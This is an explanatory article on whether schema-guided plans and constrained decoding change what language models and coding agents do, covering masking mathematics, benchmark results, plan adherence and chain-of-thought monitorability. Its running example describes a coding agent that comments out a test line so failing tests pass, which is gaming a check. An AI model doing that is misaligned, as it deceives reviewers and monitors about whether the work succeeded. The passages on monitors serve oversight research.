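# Whether forcing structured plans changes what AI systems actually do

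## What a structured plan is and how it is imposed on a model

A structured plan is a plan that a language model writes in a prescribed form, such as numbered steps or named fields, before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers routinely ask for such plans. Software that grades essays may require a completed checklist before the grade, and software that edits code may require a statement of purpose before each command. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, call this practice schema-guided reasoning and attribute its popularity to the expectation that people can control the outcome by inspecting and correcting the plan. Many developers also hope that planning first will improve the work. The format alone does not guarantee either benefit. A model can write a plan and then do something else, or it can do what the plan describes for reasons the plan does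 not include.

### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word, part of a longer word or a bracket. At each step the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. Earlier tokens can influence later ones, but ordinary generation never goes back to revise them. A plan can therefore shape an answer only if the model writes the plan first, because a plan written afterward can only describe or defend the answer.

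A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It resembles a structured plan but is free-form. Many current models write it in a "thinking" passage separate from the visible output.

Suppose that a developer wants a coding program to repair some software whose tests fail. Every response from the model must be a JSON object. JSON is a text format that stores data as named fields between braces, and here the fields are `plan`, `reason` and `command`:

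```json
{
  "plan": ["Find out why parse_date fails",
           "Correct parse_date in dates.py",
           "Run the tests again"],
  "reason": "parse_date may swap the day and the month",
  "command": "sed -n '1,60p' dates.py"
}
```

Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a coding program in which the model must supply two fields with every command it runs. The first, `type`, is chosen from seven kinds of act, and the second, `reason`, is free text.

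### Asking, describing and blocking

The simplest way to get this object is to ask for it in the prompt. This makes the right format more likely but leaves every other output possible. For example, the model may omit the reason, or open with a friendly sentence that the receiving program cannot parse. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that prompting and further training change how probable a token is but do not remove any token from the set of options.

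A developer can be more exact by writing a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain, their types and their order. The schema for the example would define `plan` as a list of strings and `reason` and `command` as strings, with all three required. Here `plan` is a plan field, which the model must fill before it gives the answer or action. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a similar small schema for the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The schema puts a list called `reasoning_steps` before a field called `answer`. OpenAI's reason is that a separate field for reasoning can improve the final response.

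Small choices in a schema can determine whether the plan is able to affect the rest of the output. According to OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, fields are generated in the order the schema lists them. According to Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Structured outputs*, required fields come first and optional fields follow. With Claude, a developer who marked `command` as required and `plan` as optional would therefore get the command first, too late for the plan to influence it. Field names also have an effect. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model generates each field's name before its value, so a field called `justification` may lead to different text from one called `plan`, even if the rest of the schema is identical.

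A schema has to be enforced by software. One way is to check each finished output and send it back to the model if it doesn't follow the schema. In the system Bobadilla and colleagues built, a command does not run if it has no type or if its reason is shorter than 20 characters. The model receives an error message and must try again.

Constrained decoding acts earlier, during generation. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every option that would break the required format to zero and rescales the rest. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid outputs, and after every token works out which tokens the rules allow next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that other systems compile the schema into a state machine and store a list of permitted tokens for each state, so each check is a quick table lookup.

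In the coding example, the output must begin with an opening brace, perhaps after some blank space. Next the software permits only the characters that spell out `"plan"`, and the model cannot reach `"command"` until it has closed the list of steps. Inside each step's quotation marks, though, nearly any token is allowed, so the method guarantees that a plan exists but not that it is good. Anthropic's version cannot set a minimum string length or require more than one item in a list, so a one-step plan reading "Fix it" would ordinarily pass. The output may not even match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through.

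### The agent loop and the harness

All three of these methods govern text. The coding program also takes actions, which makes it an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form of this loop that most later designs build on. The model writes a thought and then an action, and the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result as an observation.

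In ReAct's formal description, an agent at step *t* has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which holds everything it has seen and done so far, and it chooses an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. A thought is a choice from *L*. It is added to the context, so that *c<sub>t+1</sub>* = (*c<sub>t</sub>*, thought), but it does not change the outside world or return an observation. In the example, `plan` and `reason` are thoughts and `command` is an action. The command prints the file, the model sees how the code handles the day and the month, and it writes the next object. The full record of actions and results on one task is the agent's trajectory. A plan in this loop affects later commands only as part of the text the model reads before writing them.

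The software around the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the model's memory. Its permission system determines which actions run, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that the harness controls what the model sees and when execution may stop.

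Because the harness carries out the actions, it can enforce a plan in a way that no text format can. It stores the plan as data and runs only the actions that belong to the current step. If that step is "Correct parse_date in dates.py", the harness can refuse any command that writes to another file, whatever the model generates. (The plan modes of some coding products work partly on this principle.)

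A plan is advisory if it only sits in the model's context, and enforced if the harness uses it to decide which actions can run and in what order. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiment around this difference. One group of agents had no explicit plan. Another wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in view. In a third arrangement, the model declared a type of planning, and fixed software sent the task to a program that imposed the matching order of work. An enforced plan can still change during the task. One of these programs lets the agent revise the remaining steps after each result.

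Plans also differ in who writes them. The developer writes an instructed plan, such as a standing rule to run the tests before and after every edit, while the agent writes a declared plan itself. Either kind can be advisory or enforced. An agent that ignores an instructed plan disobeys the developer. Ignoring a declared plan is more serious for a reviewer who approved the work based on it, because the plan was an inaccurate forecast of what the agent would do.

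### Three failures in the example

Sometimes the format makes the plan worse. The model might have considered several suspect functions before settling on `parse_date` if it had been free to write as it liked. When it has to fill in a list of steps straight away, it plans to rewrite `format_date`, which was working, and the command then carries out that bad plan. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures the loss as performance with a free-form answer minus performance with a required format. It also separates two possible causes, the request for a format in the prompt and the blocking of tokens during generation, by running the same prompt with and without the blocking.

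Commercial services tend to combine token blocking with prompting, as Anthropic's system does by automatically adding a prompt that explains the format. The system doesn't constrain the model's thinking, so the model may decide on its answer in free text before it starts the structured output. Anthropic also warns in its guide that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. A plan field in such a system probably holds a summary of reasoning the model did elsewhere.

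In another failure, the plan is sound but the command doesn't follow it. The plan still calls for correcting `parse_date` in `dates.py`, but the command is `sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py`, which comments out line 22 of the test file and disables whatever check was there. The JSON is valid and every field is present, but neither the schema nor constrained decoding checks whether the command matches the plan. The result may look like success because the tests now pass.

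Oota and colleagues measure this kind of gap with plan adherence, the degree to which the executed actions complete the plan's steps. They separately check whether the steps happened in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Low adherence is not always a fault, because an agent that reads the file and finds `parse_date` correct should depart from the plan.

The last failure is harder to see because the plan, the reason and the command all agree. The plan reads "Edit line 22 of test.py, then run the tests", the reason reads "Line 22 makes the tests fail", and the command is the same `sed` edit. Each statement is true, but a reviewer still cannot tell whether the agent is temporarily disabling a check to isolate the fault or removing a check that it could not satisfy. Bobadilla and colleagues use this command to argue that a tool call, the model's request that the harness run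 something, does not reveal its purpose. A compulsory `reason` field gives the model a place to state that purpose, but the model can fill it with a description of the problem instead.

### Agreement and dependence

Suppose the plan names `parse_date` and the command edits `parse_date`. The output is self-consistent, meaning that the stated plan agrees with the model's decision. (Yao and colleagues, like many others, use "self-consistency" differently, for a majority vote over many sampled answers.) But the plan may not have produced the command. If the error message also named `parse_date`, the model might have edited that function whatever the plan contained. Causal faithfulness is a stronger property because it requires the decision to depend on the stated plan, so that changing the plan changes the decision.

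Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that many published tests of faithfulness measured self-consistency instead. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could produce its explanation and its answer through separate internal processes that happen to agree.

An editing test can distinguish self-consistency from reliance on the plan. In the version by Somov and colleagues, *M* is the plan or checklist that the model wrote, *Y* is its decision, and *C*(*M*) is the decision that *M* implies. The output is self-consistent if *Y* = *C*(*M*). The experimenter then keeps the task fixed, replaces *M* with an edited version *M*\*, and asks for a new decision *Y*\*. A model that relies on the plan should give *Y*\* = *C*(*M*\*). This comparison requires *C* to be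 a definite calculation, such as adding up the items of a grading rubric. Coding plans rarely allow such a calculation because many different commands could carry out the same step, such as correcting `parse_date`. An editing test on a coding agent therefore needs a looser standard or a judge.

Researchers disagree about how much such a test proves. Parcalabescu and Frank hold that tests that examine only a model's outputs cannot establish faithfulness to its inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input shifts the model's output, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. This seems right, and causal faithfulness requires only that dependence. To identify the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model.

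### Readable plans and useful plans

A reviewer needs plans to be legible, that is, easy to follow. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Under their rules, a text can count as legible even if its reasoning is confused or uninformative about the model's final output. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. The plan to edit line 22 is perfectly legible but has poor coverage.

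Safety teams want monitorability, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines, following Guan and colleagues, as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. The monitor may be a person, a program or a second model. The property may concern the outcome, the steps that led to it, or the influences behind it, and an output that is enough to predict one of these may not be enough to predict another. From the `sed` command alone, a monitor can see that the agent has altered a test. It would need some record of the reasoning to find out whether the agent first tried to repair the function, and still more to learn why the agent gave up. Numbered steps and named fields make a text easier to read, but they don't necessarily make the agent's behaviour easier to predict.

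### What each kind of evidence can settle

Research on structured plans addresses three questions, and they call for different evidence.

There are three kinds of evidence on whether a required structure changes how well a model reasons. Mathematical results show how blocking tokens changes the model's probabilities, but not how many more answers a particular model will get wrong as a result. Benchmark comparisons measure that directly by giving a model the same problems with and without a required format. For longer tasks, researchers run experiments in which they add, remove or change an agent's plan.

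Audits of agent runs measure adherence by comparing an agent's declared plan with the actions that follow, but an agent may adhere to its plan simply because the task has one obvious route. Editing the plan tests whether the actions depend on it, and examining the model's internal activity may show when it settled on an action. When a harness enforces the plan by permitting only planned actions, adherence follows largely from the design, so it is more useful to measure what the harness blocks and what drawbacks the restriction has.

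Researchers test whether a structured plan helps a monitor catch bad behaviour by using runs in which they already know what the agent did, and comparing how much the monitor catches with and without the plan. Studies of human reviewers are also necessary, since a person with forty plans to approve may skim them. Records from deployed products show what people approve in practice, but they are weak evidence about what reviewers miss, because usually nobody has established which approved plans hid something bad.

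## What the mathematics of constrained decoding predicts

A short formula describes how constrained decoding changes a model's probabilities, and two papers draw conclusions from it that seem to conflict. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) argues that blocking tokens distorts generation and steers models toward well-formed but wrong answers. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking tokens cannot lower expected accuracy. The two papers compare the constrained output with different things.

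### The masking rule

Researchers usually call the blocking step masking. Let *p*(*y* | *h*) be the probability that the model gives to token *y* after the text *h*, and let *V*(*h*) be the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The rule of blocking and rescaling then reads:

*q*(*y* | *h*) = *p*(*y* | *h*) / *Z*(*h*) if *y* is in *V*(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

Here *Z*(*h*) is the total probability the model gave to the tokens in *V*(*h*). If the format requires an opening brace and the model would have written one only 5% of the time, *Z* is 0.05 and masking raises the brace's probability to 1.

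Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete valid output *s*:

*Q*(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z<sub>T</sub>*),

where *P*(*s*) is its probability without masking. Each *Z* lies between 0 and 1, so masking never makes a valid output less probable. It does not raise all valid outputs by the same factor, though.

### How masking changes the choice among valid outputs

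Suppose a schema has a field for the file to edit and permits only `dates.py` and `format.py`, but the model would usually name `date_utils.py`. Its first token is *A* ("date") with probability 0.9 and *B* ("format") with probability 0.1. It goes on to complete a permitted name 1% of the time after *A* and 90% of the time after *B*.

Both first tokens can begin a permitted name, so the software blocks neither, and the model picks *A* 90% of the time. The software blocks the rest of `date_utils.py` only after that choice, when `dates.py` is the only name left. The masked model therefore names `dates.py` in 90% of its outputs.

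Now suppose that the developer lets the model write freely and keeps only the valid outputs. The model reaches `dates.py` with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and `format.py` with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Valid outputs make up 0.099 of the total, so `dates.py` accounts for 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9% of them, and `format.py` for the other 91%. This is the model's true distribution over valid outputs:

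*P*(*s* | valid) = *P*(*s*) / *P*(valid).

Conditioning on the constraint divides both names' probabilities by the same number, 0.099. Masking divides the probability of `dates.py` by 0.01 and that of `format.py` by 0.9, so the name the model was less likely to complete gets the larger boost.

The distortion can arise even when the model gives every string the same probability. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits at random under a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. The true distribution gives each of these 17 strings the same probability. Masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

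Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking a token is exact only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid finish. A plan field that accepts any string comes close to meeting this condition, since almost any sentence can end with a closing quotation mark. A field restricted to a short list of values may be far from meeting it. The researchers measured the gap for the model Qwen3-8B on JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In the file example, it is 0.81.

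### Attempts to recover the true distribution

Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to sample from the model's true distribution over valid outputs. The correct rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints after that token, would produce a valid output. In the file example, *A* gets 0.9 × 0.01 and *B* gets 0.1 × 0.9, which rescale to the 9% and 91% above.

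These chances are seldom known in advance. Nie and colleagues show that calculating them exactly for general grammars is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems whose solutions are easy to check. The simplest way to avoid this calculation is rejection sampling, which generates freely and discards every invalid output. It takes about ten attempts per valid output in the file example, but far more when valid outputs are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test scripts in a strict format, and only 2 of 500 were valid.

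*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes Park and colleagues' method as a sampler that records each invalid output and subtracts that output's probability before trying again. In the file example, the weight of *A* would fall from 0.9 toward 0.009 as the sampler ruled out `date_utils.py` and other invalid names. The method converges to the true distribution, but slowly when the model can produce many different invalid outputs. On the test scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 of its samples were further from the true distribution than samples from plain masking. Their alternative starts with an output generated by masking, cuts it at a random point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to the model's probabilities.

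Özgü and colleagues estimate beforehand how likely an output is to be valid. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record which are valid, and train a small program to predict validity from the state of the parser, the software that tracks the position in the grammar. Averaged across their grammars, the fullest versions cut the divergence from the true distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking leaves, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

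### Why masking cannot lower accuracy under fixed conditions

A distorted distribution need not be a less accurate one. Nguyen and colleagues fix the prompt *x* and the reasoning *R* that the model has already written, and let *Y*\* be the correct answer in the required format. Without masking, the expected accuracy is the probability that the model writes *Y*\*. With masking, it is that probability divided by the product of the *Z* values along the way:

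*Q*(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) = *P*(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × … × *Z<sub>T</sub>*) ≥ *P*(*Y*\* | *x*, *R*).

The inequality holds because the divisor is at most 1. Accuracy strictly rises if the model could have produced *Y*\* and the mask removes at least one token the model might have chosen while generating it. A tighter constraint can therefore help more. For example, some competition problems have whole-number answers from 0 to 999, and a schema that enforces this range removes more wrong answers than one that accepts any string.

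The file example bears this out. The table gives the probability of a correct output, depending on which file is correct.

| Correct file | Free output | Masking | True distribution over valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `dates.py` | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| `format.py` | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |

Masking beats free output in both rows, as the theorem requires. But when `format.py` is correct, masking gains one percentage point, while the true distribution gains almost 82. The theorem guarantees that masking does no worse than free output, but not that it is the best way to obtain a valid answer.

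Masking also changes the kind of error. When `format.py` is correct, about 90% of outputs without masking are invalid and fewer than 1% are valid but wrong. The receiving program could detect the invalid outputs and retry the same prompt until one is valid. This is rejection sampling, and it would give the correct file 91% of the time. With masking, every output is valid, but 90% name the wrong file. A developer who checks only for parsing errors would see them disappear and miss the wrong file names.

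The proof assumes that the free and masked models have the same prompt, the same expected format, and the same reasoning before the answer. It also assumes that the format permits the correct answer. If the file that needs editing is `date_utils.py` and the format excludes it, the free model could still name it up to 89% of the time, while the masked model never can.

Finally, the theorem requires scoring that counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues apply this rule even to valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the markers that many models put around code. They admit that this may seem harsh, but a schema that forbids the fence would block those outputs, and the theorem would fail if the scorer accepted them. Lee and colleagues score more generously when they measure the format tax. If an output does not parse, they search it for the answer, and for mathematics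 they use a second model as the judge. Under that scoring, masking can lower accuracy without contradicting the theorem.

These conditions also explain most of the disagreement with Reddy and colleagues. Their measure of distortion adds up log(1/*Z*) over the output tokens, so it is large whenever the format forces tokens that the model would rarely have chosen. In one of their examples, the model must solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 for *x* and give the answer in a single-field JSON object. The masked model gives 27, which is 81 divided by 3, an intermediate step. The same model gives the correct answer, 14, if it writes an unconstrained draft before filling in the object.

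Forcing the opening brace does not bias the choice among valid outputs, since all of them begin with it, but it makes the model answer without first working through the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare the masked model with an unmasked one that must also produce the bare object, so an unmasked model that explains the solution in prose scores zero. Reddy and colleagues care about the correct answer the model could have reached in prose. Their draft also changes the reasoning before the answer, which the theorem holds fixed.

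### When the format constrains the reasoning

A structured plan usually puts the reasoning inside the format, so the mask can affect it too. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases, based on which pairs of reasoning text and answer the constraint permits. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint excludes every pair with the correct answer, and is perfect if it permits only those pairs. Real constraints nearly always remove some pairs and keep a mix of correct and incorrect ones, so accuracy may rise or fall.

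The original proof does not apply here because a model can now reach a correct answer by many routes, and the constraint may remove some of them. The formula still applies to each route that remains. Suppose that a model solves a problem by a short plan 30% of the time and by a long plan 40% of the time, for an accuracy of 70%. A schema that permits at most three steps removes the long plan. Masking cannot make the short plan less likely, so accuracy stays at 30% or more, but the formula does not guarantee that it returns to 70%. The loss can be no larger than the probability of the correct routes that the schema removed.

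Developers rarely know which routes those are. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" is a mild constraint, and it helped in most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 percentage points.

### Room for step-by-step computation

A format can also fail by leaving no room for reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to analyse this failure in transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps per token, however large the problem. To perform more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

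A model might be asked whether any route leads from town *s* to town *t* on a map of one-way roads. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model must decide in one token. A larger map may have longer routes, but the model has the same number of layers to trace them. If it can write before answering, it can list the towns it has reached and extend the list with each new token.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that under any grammar with a finite set of outputs, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. This is because a finite set of outputs has a longest member, so the number of tokens cannot grow with the problem, and a fixed number of fixed-depth passes still has fixed depth. The road problem is among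 the hardest in a class called NL, which most researchers believe is larger than TC<sup>0</sup>. If they are right, no transformer can solve the road problem for maps of every size under a yes-or-no grammar.

Adding grammar rules that let the model reason before it answers restores the lost power. If *G* is the grammar for answers, the enlarged grammar is *G<sub>a</sub>* → *R G*, where *R* permits reasoning text of any length and the answer after it must still follow *G*. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. For any Turing machine that finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, Banerjee and colleagues construct a transformer that writes one token per step and then gives the machine's output. A system in *SEVerA* (2026) keeps the same power by also allowing any number of reasoning tokens before the output.

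Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the negative result covers only finite sets of outputs. The positive result concerns a transformer built for one particular machine. Neither predicts how well a trained model will do on a given problem. A field limited to 10,000 tokens is mathematically finite but leaves ample room for most tasks, while a plan of three choices from short menus leaves hardly any.

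*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a similar effect in practice. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, solved 60% of the hard mathematics problems in one set when it could reason freely. When the interface forced it to reply with a function call, it wrote only the call's arguments, used fewer than half as many tokens, and solved 10%. Because these problems have a fixed size, the drop illustrates the theorem but does not test it.

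### Why the reason must come before the answer

The position of the room matters as much as its size. Suppose that a schema asks for the answer *a* first and the reason *r* second. An ordinary language model generates from left to right, so the probability of the pair is

*P*(*a*, *r* | *x*) = *P*(*a* | *x*) × *P*(*r* | *x*, *a*).

The first factor does not include the reason, so the model has to produce the answer without the extra computation that the reason field allows, just as it does under Banerjee and colleagues' answer-only grammar. If the reason comes first, the second factor becomes *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*), and the answer can draw on every intermediate result in the reason. Masking does not change this, because the mask at each token depends only on the text so far.

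The argument applies only to the text of the reason itself. A prompt that announces a justification field may still influence the answer, since the model reads the prompt first. A model that reasons in a separate thinking passage before answering also loses less by writing its justification after the answer. In an agent loop, a reason written after one command cannot improve that command, but it may improve the next, because the model can read the reason before writing the next command.

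The left-to-right assumption does not hold for diffusion language models, which start with every output position blank and can fill them in any order. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, lost up to 67% of the accuracy it had with the reasoning first, while the diffusion model LLaDA lost at most 14%. LLaDA fills in the tokens it is most confident about first, and on the hardest arithmetic problems it settled the answer only after about 203 of 256 steps, even though the answer came first in the output.

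For other models, developers have to put the fields in the right order in the schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced that Gemini 2.5 and later models, like OpenAI's, generate fields in the order of the schema's keys. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. The system puts a free-text reasoning field at the start of each derivation and verdict so that the model reasons before it commits to either.

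### The effect of asking for a format

None of these results covers the effect of requesting a format in the prompt. The format tax combines that effect with the effect of masking. Under the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, masking cannot cause a loss, but the theorem does not limit the loss from the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for the larger part of the tax in most of the open models they tested.

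Asking for JSON changes the prompt *x*, which changes every probability the formulas take as given. The model may write shorter reasoning, try a different method or imitate text that usually surrounds JSON in its training data. The size and direction of the change depend on the model's training, so researchers have to measure it.

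## Benchmark tests of free and structured answers

Most of the benchmark tests below used a schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, so the reasoning field served as a simple plan. The first large comparison, in 2024, started a dispute about whether structure harms reasoning.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on seven tasks. Three of the tasks required reasoning. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, and in Shuffled Objects, it follows a series of swaps. The other four were classification tasks, in which the model picks a label from a fixed list.

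The models answered in ordinary language, in a format requested in the prompt, and in JSON mode, a provider setting for producing valid JSON. Because small changes in wording can shift scores, the researchers averaged over several versions of each prompt.

When the prompt asked for JSON with named fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 76.6% to 49.3%, Llama 3 8B's from 74.7% to 48.9%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely fell. Asking for JSON without naming the fields had much less effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% and Claude 3 Haiku 87.0%. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions weaken reasoning, and that stricter restrictions generally weaken it more.

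Some of this loss probably came from broken syntax. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K did not parse, close to its 63-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 23% and 26 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON almost always parsed, so syntax errors can't explain most of its loss. In JSON mode, the same model scored under 2% on Last Letter, and the researchers found that all of its responses gave the answer before the reason, without working through the names first.

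On classification tasks, by contrast, structured answers were often more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right diagnosis for 84.9% of patient descriptions in JSON mode, compared with 41.6% when it answered in ordinary language. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced errors.

The company .txt, which sells structured generation, disputed the main result in Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the free and structured conditions used different prompts. In one JSON-mode run on Last Letter, the prompt told Llama 3 8B to use a tool but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt also criticized the use of a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from free text. The same recorded free-text responses scored 35% with a strict text search, 57% with Claude's extraction and 61% with a more flexible search.

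Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B. On Last Letter, a rewritten JSON prompt scored 73% without enforcement and 77% with it. The gains were one point on GSM8K and three points on Shuffled Objects. These differences are small and come from a single model, and Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so four points is six answers. Because both Last Letter conditions asked for JSON, the comparison can show the effect of blocking tokens but not whether asking for JSON made the model reason worse.

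The prompts had other faults. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of the Shuffled Objects prompt listed seven choices after an instruction to pick one of four. Tam and colleagues' own later test produced much smaller losses. With GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's enforced schemas, the score fell from 94.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 82.9% to 81.8% on Shuffled Objects, and it rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on Last Letter. Changes in prompt wording moved most of these scores by about as much as the format did.

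### Separating the request from the blocking

Settling the argument required varying the request and the blocking separately, on more than one model. Lee and colleagues did this in 2026 with ten models. Six are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The other four, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, are closed models that companies offer over the internet.

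The models answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three benchmarks tested reasoning: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles in which the solver works out who has which attribute). The fourth, WritingBench, tested open-ended writing. For each format, the researchers varied whether the prompt included the grammar, worked examples or both, and ran every version with and without constrained decoding.

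The tests of the six open models on the reasoning benchmarks covered 144 combinations of model, benchmark, format and decoding method. The format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of them, raised it in 4, and made no significant difference in the other 68. Significant losses were most common in mathematics, at 40 of 48 combinations, compared with 26 of 48 for the logic puzzles and 6 of 48 for the science questions. The science count is low partly because there were few science questions, which makes a real loss harder to detect.

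The losses varied widely between models. Averaged over benchmarks and formats, Qwen3-8B lost 6.6 points without constrained decoding and 8.7 with it, while Olmo 3.1 32B lost 0.9 and 2.3. No format was consistently the worst.

When the prompt contained both the grammar and the examples, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and blocking lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found significant effects in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format. In 36 of those, the effect was present before blocking began, and in the other 3, a loss appeared only with blocking. A better decoder could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

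Richer prompts didn't remove the loss either. It persisted whether the developer supplied the grammar, worked examples or both.

One likely reason is that asking for a format shortens the visible reasoning. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the structured ones were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the text the most. This is a correlation, and both length and correctness may vary more on hard questions. The researchers also drew only one sample per question with random sampling, so some correct answers would have turned wrong in a second free-form run too.

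Writing also got worse when five of the models had to write directly in LaTeX. A second model, acting as judge, scored its quality 5 to 16 points lower. The markup itself might have lowered the scores, so Lee and colleagues removed it and had the prose judged again. The losses stayed about the same. A plan is also prose, so a format could make it worse even when the model gets a single-number final answer right.

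A required format can change answers even when no answer is wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked open questions, such as "Name a tree", with and without requiring the reply to be in a data format. The format made answers less varied overall. Their average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models shifted significantly on their own, all toward the most common answer. If the same effect applies to plans, an agent with a plan field may consider fewer unusual approaches, but this experiment used one-word answers and did not measure accuracy.

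### Matched prompts and a second verdict on the decoder

Nguyen and colleagues judged the decoder more favourably in October 2026. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve the problems and one to convert free-text answers. The tasks included GSM8K, Last Letter, and a harder, eight-name version of Last Letter. Each comparison kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only the blocking.

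The tests used two strengths of constraint. A format constraint requires the right fields but accepts any string as the answer. A validity constraint also uses knowledge of the task, for example that a Last Letter answer must have exactly four letters. With both constraints applied, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding for every model on all three tasks. This held whether the model reasoned inside the JSON, reasoned freely before writing it, or passed its free text to the converter.

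The validity constraint gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4 points. In one example, the model listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but answered "oya". The constraint forced a fourth letter, and the model added the missing "a". In another, the model had written "H E N E", which the scorer marked wrong because of the spaces, and the constraint removed them. The constraint corrected a slip in the first example and only the formatting in the second, without improving the earlier reasoning in either.

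A constraint can also exclude the words a model would otherwise choose. In a small test on film reviews, the prompt specified "Positive" or "Negative" as the answer, but the software permitted only substitutes such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points for the four models tested. Restricting answers to the two original labels had almost no effect. A plan field with a fixed list of step types could cause similar errors if the names on the list do not match the instructions.

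### Does scoring explain the disagreement?

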